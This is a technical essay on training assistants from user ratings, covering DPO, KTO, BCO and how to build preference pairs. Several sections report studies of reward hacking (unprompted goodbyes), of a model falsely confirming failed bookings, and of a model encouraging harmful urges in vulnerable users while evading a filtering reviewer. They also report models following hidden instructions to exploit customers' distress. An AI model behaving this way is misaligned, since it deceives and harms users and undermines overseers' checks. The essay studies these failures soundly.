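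| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A company that saw only the immediate ratings would have considered the two chatbots equally good. Among people who used the first chatbot, the immediate rating had no detectable correlation with the true score.

The effect was easy to produce in the shop because every customer had one clear requirement and no way to check the chatbot's claims. An office agent's users can check some answers. The company also often has records of what happened next, such as whether an employee reopened a ticket, and it could ask users for a rating two days later. Delayed ratings would take longer to collect, might be even rarer, and would partly reflect the work of whoever handled the ticket.

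### Training on heart reactions

Han and colleagues tested on live users what happens when a company trains a model to earn approval. They measured approval by the heart emoji in Meta's assistant (a "Love reaction"), partly because it correlated with continued use. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up. People who already like the product may both give hearts and come back, so this correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep more users.

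The team trained its reward model for hearts on a million examples, each containing a response and up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. Because hearts are rare, the team over-sampled responses with hearts so that they made up 10% of the examples. When tested on random pairs of responses from new conversations, one with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from topic cues, since hearts are more common in emotional conversations.

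The reward model was better at predicting how whole policies would do. For ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But none of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so none could have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Next the team trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. In each step, the model generated four responses to a prompt, a reward model scored them, and an update made the highest-scoring response more likely. Training penalized large departures from the reference policy. All three versions gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3, but the weight of the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The team then compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each.

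| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts increased as intended, although the smaller gain is only just statistically significant. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%.

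Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would shrink the percentages without changing which response wins. The gaps between scores are more informative, because the helpfulness model was built so that a gap corresponds to the odds that annotators prefer one response to the other. A gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would choose the response from the version without the heart reward about 56% of the time. Against the version with a weight of 0.1, they would choose it about 52% of the time. If the helpfulness model is accurate, the first loss is noticeable and the second is slight.

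### Why the goodbyes spread

With a weight of 0.3, the assistant sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then said it again after each of the next few messages. In another example, it answered a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Han and colleagues counted any question at the end of a response, including "How can I help you further?", so some of the missing questions were of little use. But a help-desk agent that stops asking necessary questions will file worse tickets.

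The explanation lies in the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Users tended to give hearts at the end of pleasant conversations, which is also where goodbyes appeared, so the two can be correlated even if nobody cares about the goodbye.

Suppose everyone at the invented company rates every response. Of 10,000 responses, 2,000 complete a task and get 90% approval, while 8,000 come in the middle of one and get 40%. The agent says goodbye in half of the completing responses and 2% of the others, and this makes no difference to anyone's rating. The ratings would then look like this:

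| Responses | Completing a task | Mid-task | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a goodbye | 1,000 | 160 | 83% |
| Without a goodbye | 1,000 | 7,840 | 46% |

A reward model that can't reliably tell whether a task is complete will give the goodbye some of the credit for completion. It could in principle learn from the conversation history that a goodbye in the middle of a task shouldn't raise the score, but only 160 of the 10,000 responses provide evidence of this. Reinforcement learning then makes goodbyes more common in the situations where the reward model has seen the fewest of them.

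The Meta team gave each reward model its own set of prompts, which may have made this easier. The helpfulness reward did not apply to the responses scored by the heart reward, so a premature goodbye there was not penalized as unhelpful. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest letting a response benefit from the heart reward only if its helpfulness score is high. A goodbye would then still be rewarded at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to a greeting.

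Goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. Hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million responses, while responses containing "bye" rose from 7,200 to 28,000. If a goodbye doubles the usual 0.1% chance of a heart, the 20,800 extra goodbyes would add only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, and it is harder to say whether that is reward hacking or an improvement. Someone chatting for company may well be better off with a warmer assistant, but an employee with a broken laptop gains little from one, especially since Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual responses.

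### Manipulating a vulnerable minority

The users in Meta's test could influence the assistant only collectively. A model can also learn to treat different users differently, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In their experiments, language models played the users and rated conversations with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training. The researchers trained the model on these ratings with KTO, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

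One of their four settings resembles an office agent. The model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the model told them about the error. After training, the model often said that the booking had succeeded. In other cases it carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The equivalent at the invented company would be an agent that tells an employee it has filed a ticket when the ticket system is down, and probably gets a thumbs-up for it.

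In another setting, users told the model about a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority approved of encouragement to act on the urge. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and still treated everyone else properly. It relied on clues in the background information about each user, even when that information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

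A simplified calculation shows why training favours this behaviour. Suppose that 2% of users approve only of encouragement and the other 98% only of sound advice. Encouraging everyone earns 2% approval, and giving everyone sound advice earns 98%. A policy that can tell the two groups apart and respond to each accordingly earns 100%. Training can produce such a policy whenever the context contains a usable clue to the user's group, because a policy sets the probability of each response separately for each context. No user has to intend harm, unlike in the attack described in *LLM Hypnosis*.

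Paid annotators are less exposed to this problem because the model usually has no information about them and can only exploit weaknesses they share. An office agent, by contrast, may have an employee's department, job title and past conversations in its context.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the safety examples, these tests were poor at detecting the harm. Scores often did not change after training on ratings, and they showed no difference at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

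The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it, and none of the four variants was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the reviewing model was less likely to flag. Where the filter did recognise open encouragement or extreme agreement, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed.

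These results show what training on ratings can cause, but not how often it does so in practice. The models were small and date from 2024, although the researchers found similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that one of the four settings was unrealistic. They argue that the problem can arise even if a company has only a few such users. The booking result doesn't even require such users, since anyone who can't see the error might approve of a false confirmation.

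### Evidence from newer models

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers parts of this question with newer models. It reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs and behaviour change, which can't be measured with simulated users.

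Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. They gave each model a hidden instruction to promote the option it would not normally recommend. In one example, an airline customer with very little money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant, instructed to promote the voucher, cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it. Fourteen models followed the hidden instruction, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The other model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, followed the instruction in at most 2.1% of replies.

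This shows that most of these models can exploit a vulnerability when they have a reason to. Their reason here was a goal in their instructions, so we can't conclude that training on ratings would also give them a reason. GPT-6.1-sol resisted almost completely, so the behaviour isn't inevitable in a capable model. But that resistance might not last through training, since the Llama model that Williams and colleagues used also behaved well beforehand.

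Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Training on such ratings would reward the manipulation. Jiang and colleagues also found that language models without special training could tell exploitative sales talk from other sales talk with an average accuracy of at most 62%, while detectors trained on examples reached 79%. A company that filters its training data with a general-purpose model may therefore miss the subtler cases, as happened in the booking experiment.

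### Reward or ranking

The two Meta teams disagree about how to use such signals. Han and colleagues use hearts as one of three rewards and recommend trying several weights to find one that does little damage. Nie and colleagues use predicted thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help choose training examples. In their method, called rejection sampling, a model writes several responses to a real user's prompt, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. Annotators' preferences remain the main reward in the reinforcement learning that follows.

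In practice the two methods are more similar than they sound, since Han and colleagues also have the model write four responses and learn from the best. The main difference is how many rounds of this the model goes through before someone checks the result. If 0.72% of responses contain "bye", the chance that at least one of four does is 1 − (1 − 0.0072)⁴, or 2.8%. Even a score that always ranked those responses first could not raise their share of the chosen examples above 2.8%. If the retrained model then said "bye" in 2.8% of its responses and the company repeated the process, the limit would rise to 11%, and after another such round to 37%.

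Ranking once per release therefore limits how far a biased score can move the model. The heart-trained model went through about 10,000 steps, yet goodbyes reached only 2.8%, possibly because the other rewards and the penalty for diverging from the reference policy kept them low. Nie and colleagues build a new set of examples for each version, so a bias can still accumulate across releases, but an A/B test between releases gives them a chance to catch it.

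Neither team's evidence settles the question. In Han and colleagues' live test, giving hearts a small weight in training brought more hearts but slightly lowered helpfulness scores. Because the training rewarded hearts, the increase can't show that users were better served. The helpfulness scores came from a reward model, not from the people in the test.

Nie and colleagues cite the four biases and the failure of their twelfth version in live use as reasons for caution. The reward they overoptimised in that version appears to have been a model of annotators' preferences on user conversations, not of thumbs ratings. If so, the failure is a reason to be careful with any learned reward, but only weak evidence about user ratings in particular. The team calls the use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open question. The two products also differ. One is a general assistant and the other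 is a set of characters to chat with, so a method could suit one and not the other.

A direct comparison would start from one policy and one set of ratings. One arm would get a version trained without the ratings, another a version that used them only for ranking, and a third a version that used them as a weighted reward. A fourth could test the proposal by Han and colleagues to count hearts only when helpfulness is high. The versions trained on ratings should be about equally far from the reference policy. Otherwise a difference between arms might only show that one method had changed the model more.

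The comparison would have to use outcomes that the training did not reward. At the invented company, these could be the share of tickets that employees reopen, ratings given a week later, and reviewers' checks of accuracy and refusals on randomly chosen tasks. If the weighted reward improved these more than ranking did, that would support Han and colleagues. If it only earned more thumbs-up while employees reopened more tickets, Nie and colleagues would be right to keep ratings out of the reward.

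## Turning thumbs ratings into preference pairs

DPO needs preference pairs, but the hypothetical company has only 280 individual thumbs ratings, nearly all on different tasks. The derivation of DPO shows why the company's engineers can't simply match each thumbs-up with a thumbs-down.

### From preferences to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options. It assumes that every response y to a context x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of somebody preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

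P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With no gap, the chance is 50%. With a gap of 1, it is 73%.

The policy π should earn a high reward without moving far from the reference policy π_ref. For each context, training therefore maximises the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The logarithm in this formula, called the log-ratio, is positive for responses that are more likely under the new policy than under the reference policy and negative for those that are less likely. Its average over the new policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

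This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into minimising the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y) / β. Now define a policy

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise then equals the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) doesn't depend on π, the minimum comes when the divergence is zero, and the best policy is π* itself.

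For the employee with the broken laptop, the reference policy gave a 70% chance to suggestions and 30% to filing a ticket. Suppose suggestions have a reward of 0, a ticket has a reward of 0.1, and β is 0.1. Multiplying the ticket's 0.3 by e gives 0.815, and the suggestions stay at 0.7. Z(x) is the sum, 1.515, so the best policy files a ticket 54% of the time. With β at 1, it would file one only 32% of the time.

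Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both contain the same term β · log Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is a formula for people's preferences that contains only the two policies. Replacing π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability it implies for the observed choice gives the DPO loss:

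loss = −log σ(β · log(π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)))

Here y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one.

### A worked update

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some updates, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −1. The chosen response is now 7.4 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the rejected one 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3, and the loss has fallen to 0.554.

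Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β · σ(−margin). This weight was 0.050 at the start and is now 0.043. For a pair the policy still ranked in the wrong order, with a margin of −0.3, it would be 0.057. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both good and bad tool calls fell during DPO training on pairs that often differed only in the value of one parameter. An office agent would produce many such pairs, for example two ticket-system calls that differ only in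 priority. Engineers can watch for the problem by tracking the probability of the chosen responses separately from the loss.

### Why both responses need the same context

The terms with Z cancel when both responses in a pair have the same context. If the invented company matched each of its 80 thumbs-up with each of its 200 thumbs-down, the training software would probably accept the 16,000 pairs, but the contexts in each pair, x₁ and x₂, would differ. The gap in reward would then also contain β · (log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂)), which nobody can compute. Training without this term would treat a difference between two tasks as a difference between two responses.

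Suppose one employee gives a thumbs-up to an answer about leave and another gives a thumbs-down to advice about a laptop. Employees may approve of most answers about leave and be annoyed about laptops whatever the agent writes. Training on these two responses as a preference pair would make the laptop advice less likely, even if it was the best possible advice. Some other response to the laptop question would have to become more likely, but the pair contains no information about which one.

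Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer in a context, such as 5 to every answer about leave, changes neither the predicted preferences between those answers nor the best policy. Comparisons within a context therefore can't show whether an answer about leave deserves a higher reward than one about laptops.

Nie and colleagues at Meta wanted to train on difficult prompts and first selected those whose responses had the lowest average reward scores. Longer conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty, so role-play and romantic prompts were over-represented fourfold. The team switched to prompts where the scores of several responses varied most, which requires comparing scores only within each prompt.

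An agent can receive the same question in different contexts. If a contractor and a permanent employee both ask which hotels they can book, the correct answers may differ. The help pages the agent retrieves may also change between requests. Engineers can treat two contexts as equal only if they are confident that the differences don't affect which response is better.

### Natural pairs are rare

If each response has an independent 1% chance of being rated, two responses to the same context will both get ratings in 1 of 10,000 cases. The true figure may be higher, because a user who rates one response is probably more likely to rate the next. But only cases with one good and one bad rating yield a preference pair.

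Assume again that 80% of responses at the invented company are good and that employees rate 1% of good responses and 10% of bad ones. If the agent wrote two independent responses to each of its 10,000 monthly tasks, about 3,200 tasks would have one good and one bad response. Employees would rate both responses in 0.1% of those tasks, or about three pairs a month.

Looking for feedback in users' messages gives more pairs, but not many. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 88,920 ChatGPT conversations that GPT-4 had labelled for satisfaction and dissatisfaction. About 12% of the conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% contained satisfaction. Only 491 conversations (0.55%) had a bad response that led to a revised one that satisfied the user. Even these pairs do not strictly meet the same-context rule, since the better response came after the user had complained.

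### Four ways to make pairs

Companies can produce more pairs by adding a second response to a context that already has one, or by generating both responses. The methods differ mainly in who judges the chosen response.

| Method | Chosen response | Rejected response | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | The answer the user kept | The answer the user replaced | The user may have given up, not found a better answer |
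| Side-by-side choice | The answer the user picked | The other answer | The user may choose carelessly or by appearance |
| Resampling | A new answer from the current policy | An answer with a thumbs-down | Nobody has judged the new answer |
| Ranking | The sample with the highest reward score | A sample with a lower score | The reward model may be wrong |

Regeneration takes the least extra work, because users produce the second response by clicking "try again". However, they may not prefer the final answer, since some users just want variety and others stop because they have given up. Requiring a thumbs-up on the final answer would remove much of this doubt, but it would also exclude most of the pairs. The method suits text better than actions, because an action in the first attempt, such as filing a ticket, changes the context for the second.

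In a side-by-side choice, the user sees two answers and picks one. Lambert notes that many companies use such interfaces in live products, some for training and others only to evaluate models. One of his examples is a ChatGPT screen showing two answers so similar in content that any preference would be noisy. Chatbot Arena lets voters declare a tie. A company can also show the choice to a random sample of users, which reduces selection bias as long as most of them respond. But the user only picks the better of the two answers, and both can be wrong. If employees can carry over five days of leave and the two drafts say ten and twelve, a preference for either leaves the agent wrong.

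Resampling builds pairs from thumbs-down ratings, the most common kind. For each one, the current policy writes a new response to the same task, and the new response counts as the chosen one. The invented company could make 200 pairs a month this way. Suppose people complain mostly about hard tasks, and the agent still fails on half of them. The chosen response would then be bad in 100 of the 200 pairs, and training on them could reinforce errors.

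Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the model the user's complaint and an instruction to improve on the earlier answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, first on the 491 natural pairs and then on two rounds of about 11,000 resampled ones. They scored it on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which automatically compares its answers with another model's.

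| Training | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| 491 natural pairs | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| Natural pairs, then two rounds of resampling | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |

Nearly all of the gain on WildBench came from resampling. But on AlpacaEval 2, the 491 natural pairs produced more than half of the gain, and resampling added only 0.6 percentage points after adjusting for length. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted win rate was slightly lower after the second round than after the natural pairs alone. A few hundred natural pairs may therefore be worth a lot of effort to collect. A company with only thumbs clicks would have no complaint to show the model, so its resampled answers might improve less than those in the experiment.

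In the ranking method, the policy generates several responses to each context and a reward model scores them. Lambert describes a common recipe in which engineers pair the best response with a randomly selected worse one. This works for all 10,000 tasks, not just the 280 with ratings, and both responses come from the current policy. Because both responses share a context, any bonus that the reward model gives to a whole topic cancels out, but a bonus for wordiness or pleasantries does not, so those biases remain in the pairs.

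The reward model also needs enough data. Han and colleagues advise companies to choose a signal that is plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. Their model used a million examples, and 280 ratings a month would fall far short of that.

Random errors in preference pairs tend to average out over many pairs, so they do less damage than systematic ones, such as a consistent preference for longer answers. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. They trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one annotator's label picked at random. When tested on unanimous judgements, both models were right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% before training.

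### Filtering the pairs

If the chosen response is longer in 160 of 200 pairs, the policy can reduce its loss on most of them by writing more, whatever the real reasons for the preferences. Nie and colleagues discarded generated pairs in which the two responses differed too much in length or number of emojis. They also tracked how often stock phrases such as "I feel like" appeared in chosen and rejected responses. A strict length filter also removes pairs in which the rejected answer really was too long. Keeping equal numbers of pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter would preserve some of these.

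The mix of topics in the pairs needs a separate check. If laptop problems make up 20% of tasks but 70% of pairs, training will mostly change how the agent handles laptop problems. The Meta team sampled its data so that the mix of user intentions, languages and conversation lengths matched real traffic or a chosen target. It also reserved at least 10% of the data for the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter.

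Near-duplicates can distort the mix too. When a company's network fails one morning, 40 employees may give a thumbs-down to almost the same answer. Nie and colleagues converted prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and removed prompts whose embeddings were too close together. They did this before adjusting the mix of topics, which makes sense because removing duplicates changes the mix.

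They also capped each chat character at 3% of the conversations. An office agent needs a similar cap for each employee. In the earlier example, five employees gave 100 of the 200 thumbs-down. If the company resampled all 200 and then kept at most six pairs per person, these five would supply 30 of the remaining 130 pairs, or 23% instead of 50%. The cap would discard 70 complaints, some of them probably useful, so engineers might still read them for faults they could fix in other ways.

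### KTO and its reference point

With Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), the company needs no pairs at all. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based this method on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With ρ for the log-ratio of a response, log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), the loss for one rating is:

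- thumbs-up: λ_up · (1 − σ(β · (ρ − z₀)))
- thumbs-down: λ_down · (1 − σ(β · (z₀ − ρ)))

KTO's loss falls when the score of a thumbs-up response rises above the reference point z₀ or the score of a thumbs-down response drops below it. DPO uses the rejected response as its reference point, while KTO uses the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which measures how far the policy has moved overall.

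Sampling enough responses to calculate this divergence would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from mismatched examples. Within a small batch, they pair each context with the response to a different context, such as a laptop question with an answer about leave. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched responses and replace a negative average with zero. If training makes a certain kind of text more likely after every question, z₀ also rises and the loss hardly improves. To lower the loss, the policy has to make the approved answer more likely in its own context.

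Suppose β = 0.1, z₀ = 0.5 and both weights are 1. A response with a thumbs-up and a log-ratio of +2 is 1.5 above the reference point, so its loss has fallen from its starting value of 0.5 to 1 − σ(0.15), or 0.463. A response with a thumbs-down and a log-ratio of −1 is 1.5 below the reference point, so its loss has fallen by the same amount.

The weights λ_up and λ_down compensate for unequal numbers of ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of the positive examples be 1 to 1.5 times that of the negative ones. With 80 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, the company would leave λ_down at 1 and set λ_up between 2.5 and 3.75. They suggest giving the negative examples more total weight when avoiding bad responses, such as toxic ones, matters more than producing excellent ones.

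Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is already binary, especially when one kind of rating is much more common than the other. They expect DPO to do better on preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions, because the two methods handle examples that disagree strongly with the policy differently. Suppose an employee clicks the wrong thumb on a very good answer. If β times the distance from the reference point is 5 in the wrong direction, KTO gives the example less than 3% of the influence it would have at the reference point. DPO gives a pair with a margin of −5 almost the maximum influence. KTO therefore ignores many misclicks, but it may also ignore difficult examples that the policy needs to learn from. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this risk.

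Their experiments support the claim that KTO doesn't need pairs. They removed up to 90% of the good examples from a dataset, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model still did better when trained with KTO on the remaining data than with DPO on all of it. In another test they kept one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for a model trained with DPO on all the pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so this result is better evidence that KTO can match DPO than that it is superior.

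### Selection bias in KTO

The KTO experiments started from datasets in which every response had a label, and the researchers chose which labels to remove. Users of a real agent choose which responses to rate, and the class weights don't correct for that. The recommended weights keep the ratio of total positive to total negative weight between 1 and 1.5, whether the agent succeeds on 30% of its tasks or on 95%. With the rating rates assumed above, inverse propensity weighting would make that ratio 4.

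Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that more complex weights could correct for how the data was sampled, but like inverse propensity weighting, these would be hampered by unknown rating rates and employees who never rate. KTO with equal weights also favours the majority when users disagree, which could work against a small department with unusual needs.

Another problem is that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can come from different topics. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that writes well but codes badly, so most of its thumbs-up are on writing tasks and most of its thumbs-down are on coding tasks. They prove that training a simple classifier to separate good responses from bad ones also lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, but only if both kinds of rating come from the same mix of prompts.

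Their method, BCO, restores the match by weighting each thumbs-down. The weight is the prompt type's share of the thumbs-up divided by its share of the thumbs-down. In the earlier example, laptop problems had 100 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, while questions about leave had 70 and 10. Laptop problems make up 59% of the thumbs-up and 91% of the thumbs-down, so each thumbs-down on a laptop answer gets a weight of 0.65, and each one on a leave answer gets 4.5. After weighting, laptop problems make up 59% of both sets. Only 20% of all tasks concern laptops, so BCO removes the mismatch between the two sets but not the overall bias towards laptops.

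Jung and colleagues tested the effect by mixing two groups of prompts, one with mainly good responses and the other with mainly bad ones. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both good and bad responses, KTO made a small model worse than before on the second group, while BCO improved it. At the company, the equivalent would be an agent getting worse at laptop problems because employees complain about them most.

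*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) attributes another difference to the reference point. BCO uses the midpoint between the average β-scaled log-ratios of good and bad responses, which the paper describes as less biased than KTO's estimate from other responses in the batch. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a comparison of training methods for safety in Singaporean English, also reports unstable training with KTO and suggests the reference point may be the cause. Neither finding shows which method is better for an office agent.

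None of these studies compared DPO with KTO on thumbs ratings from live users. Ethayarajh and colleagues split existing preference pairs into single examples, and Jung and colleagues converted GPT-4's scores into simulated ratings, counting the top score as a thumbs-up. Wang and colleagues used real conversations, but GPT-4 supplied the labels, and their experiment compared ways of making pairs for DPO rather than DPO with KTO. A company would have to run its own comparison, using the same starting policy and the same ratings for both methods.

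### Stale data

A company may replace the policy that generated the responses before it has collected enough ratings, so the data is no longer on-policy. DPO's standard procedure samples both responses from the reference policy. When Rafailov and colleagues had responses from another model, they first trained the reference policy to imitate the chosen ones, which reduced the mismatch. For preference data, Lambert uses "on-policy" more loosely to mean responses from the current family of models.

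Wang and colleagues tested a method called SPIN, which uses old responses that satisfied users as the chosen ones and new samples from the policy as the rejected ones. The smaller model's WildBench score fell from 48.7 to 42.9 after one round and 37.9 after two. The researchers think the fixed responses had probably become stale. However, those responses came from ChatGPT and the new samples from Qwen2.5, so the training also pushed Qwen2.5 to imitate ChatGPT. A company that reused its own agent's approved responses might see a smaller decline.

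Reward models also become less accurate on newer data. At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained one on comparisons up to September 2024. It agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the September batch, but on only 56% to 58% of each of the next three batches. A model trained on everything up to the end of December agreed with them on 74.2% of the newest batch and did equally well on the September batch. Adding new data therefore helped, and keeping the old data did no harm.

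The team also tested stale prompts with live users. It trained two models from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. Compared with older prompts, recent ones raised engagement depth (how much active users used the product) by 10.6% and engagement breadth (how regularly people used it) by 1.6%. Both models wrote new responses during training, so only the prompts could be stale. Stored preference pairs also contain old responses, and the test doesn't measure how much additional harm those do.

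Online DPO trains on new responses that the policy writes during training, instead of old ones. A reward model ranks them, and the usual DPO loss is applied to the resulting pair. Nie and colleagues compared online DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response relative to its group's average. Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0. Online DPO might use only the best and the worst. GRPO would use each score's difference from the average of 0.5, giving +0.4, +0.1, 0 and −0.5, so the second response also contributes.

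In a live test, the model trained with GRPO had 1.52% higher engagement breadth than the one trained with online DPO. The team thinks GRPO probably did better because it uses every score, and switched to it. The team also found that other design choices could matter more than the choice of loss, which fits the much larger effect of recent prompts on engagement depth. Both tests measured engagement with chat characters, so neither shows which method would train an agent to file more accurate tickets.

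The team still used offline DPO, which trains on stored pairs, as what it called a "small patch" between supervised training and reinforcement learning. The pairs covered urgent safety and style problems, image generation and general skills. One urgent problem was that the model often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. The team collected examples of this failure from live traffic, added them to the supervised and DPO data, and corrected the reward model's bias towards English. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

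This limited use of DPO suits the invented company, which could make perhaps 200 pairs a month. If many complaints are about tickets without a room number, a few dozen pairs might correct that mistake without much effect on anything else. The company can also reuse old complaints by running the current agent on the same tasks and having reviewers compare the new responses with the old ones. If the agent still makes the same mistake, a reviewer can pair its new response with a better one, so that the rejected response comes from the current agent.

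## Turning written corrections from internal users into preference pairs

A reviewer who writes a better response for a preference pair has to know what was wrong with the original. The reviewer can learn this from a written correction but not from a thumbs-down. A company's first written corrections often come from dogfood users, who are employees using the company's own product.

### What employees notice and what they miss

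Employees have some advantages as testers. They often know the right answer, so they can write "the limit is $40" where a member of the public could only click thumbs-down. An engineer can ask them what they meant. Some also notice faults that no metric covers, as OpenAI's expert testers did when the GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

Google asked its staff for such corrections in February 2023, to help train its chatbot Bard. In a guide described by 9to5Google, it asked employees to rewrite wrong answers on topics they understood well, and those who did could earn a badge on their internal profile. Entrepreneur's *Google Employees Have to Fix Bard's Bad Responses After 'Botched' Rollout* reported that the rewrites had to be "polite, casual and approachable" and in the first person. Search Engine Land noted that employees were to click thumbs-down on some kinds of answer instead of rewriting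 them. A style guide makes the rewrites more consistent, but a model trained on them will learn the guide's tone along with the corrected facts.

Zed, which makes a code editor, has described a smaller case in more detail. Its model Zeta predicts a programmer's next edit. Zed (2025) trained a first version on about 50 artificial examples written by another model, then collected examples from its own team's use. Training Zeta to imitate about 400 good examples improved it a lot. But it still sometimes made random deletions and insertions when it worked on a small part of a large file, and adding more good examples didn't seem to help. A round of DPO with about 150 selected examples, showing both good and bad edits, significantly improved these cases. Zed gives no figures for either gain. Its staff were also the first to test the next model, according to *How We Developed Zeta2*.

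Zed's employees are programmers testing a tool for programmers, so their corrections probably suit most of its customers. An office agent's first testers may be less typical. Suppose the 40 people in the invented company's IT department test a new version before the other 760 employees do. Thirty of the 40 want bare commands instead of explanations, but only 20% of the other employees do. In total, 182 of the 800 employees, or 23%, want bare commands, but anyone relying on the testers' comments would estimate 75%.

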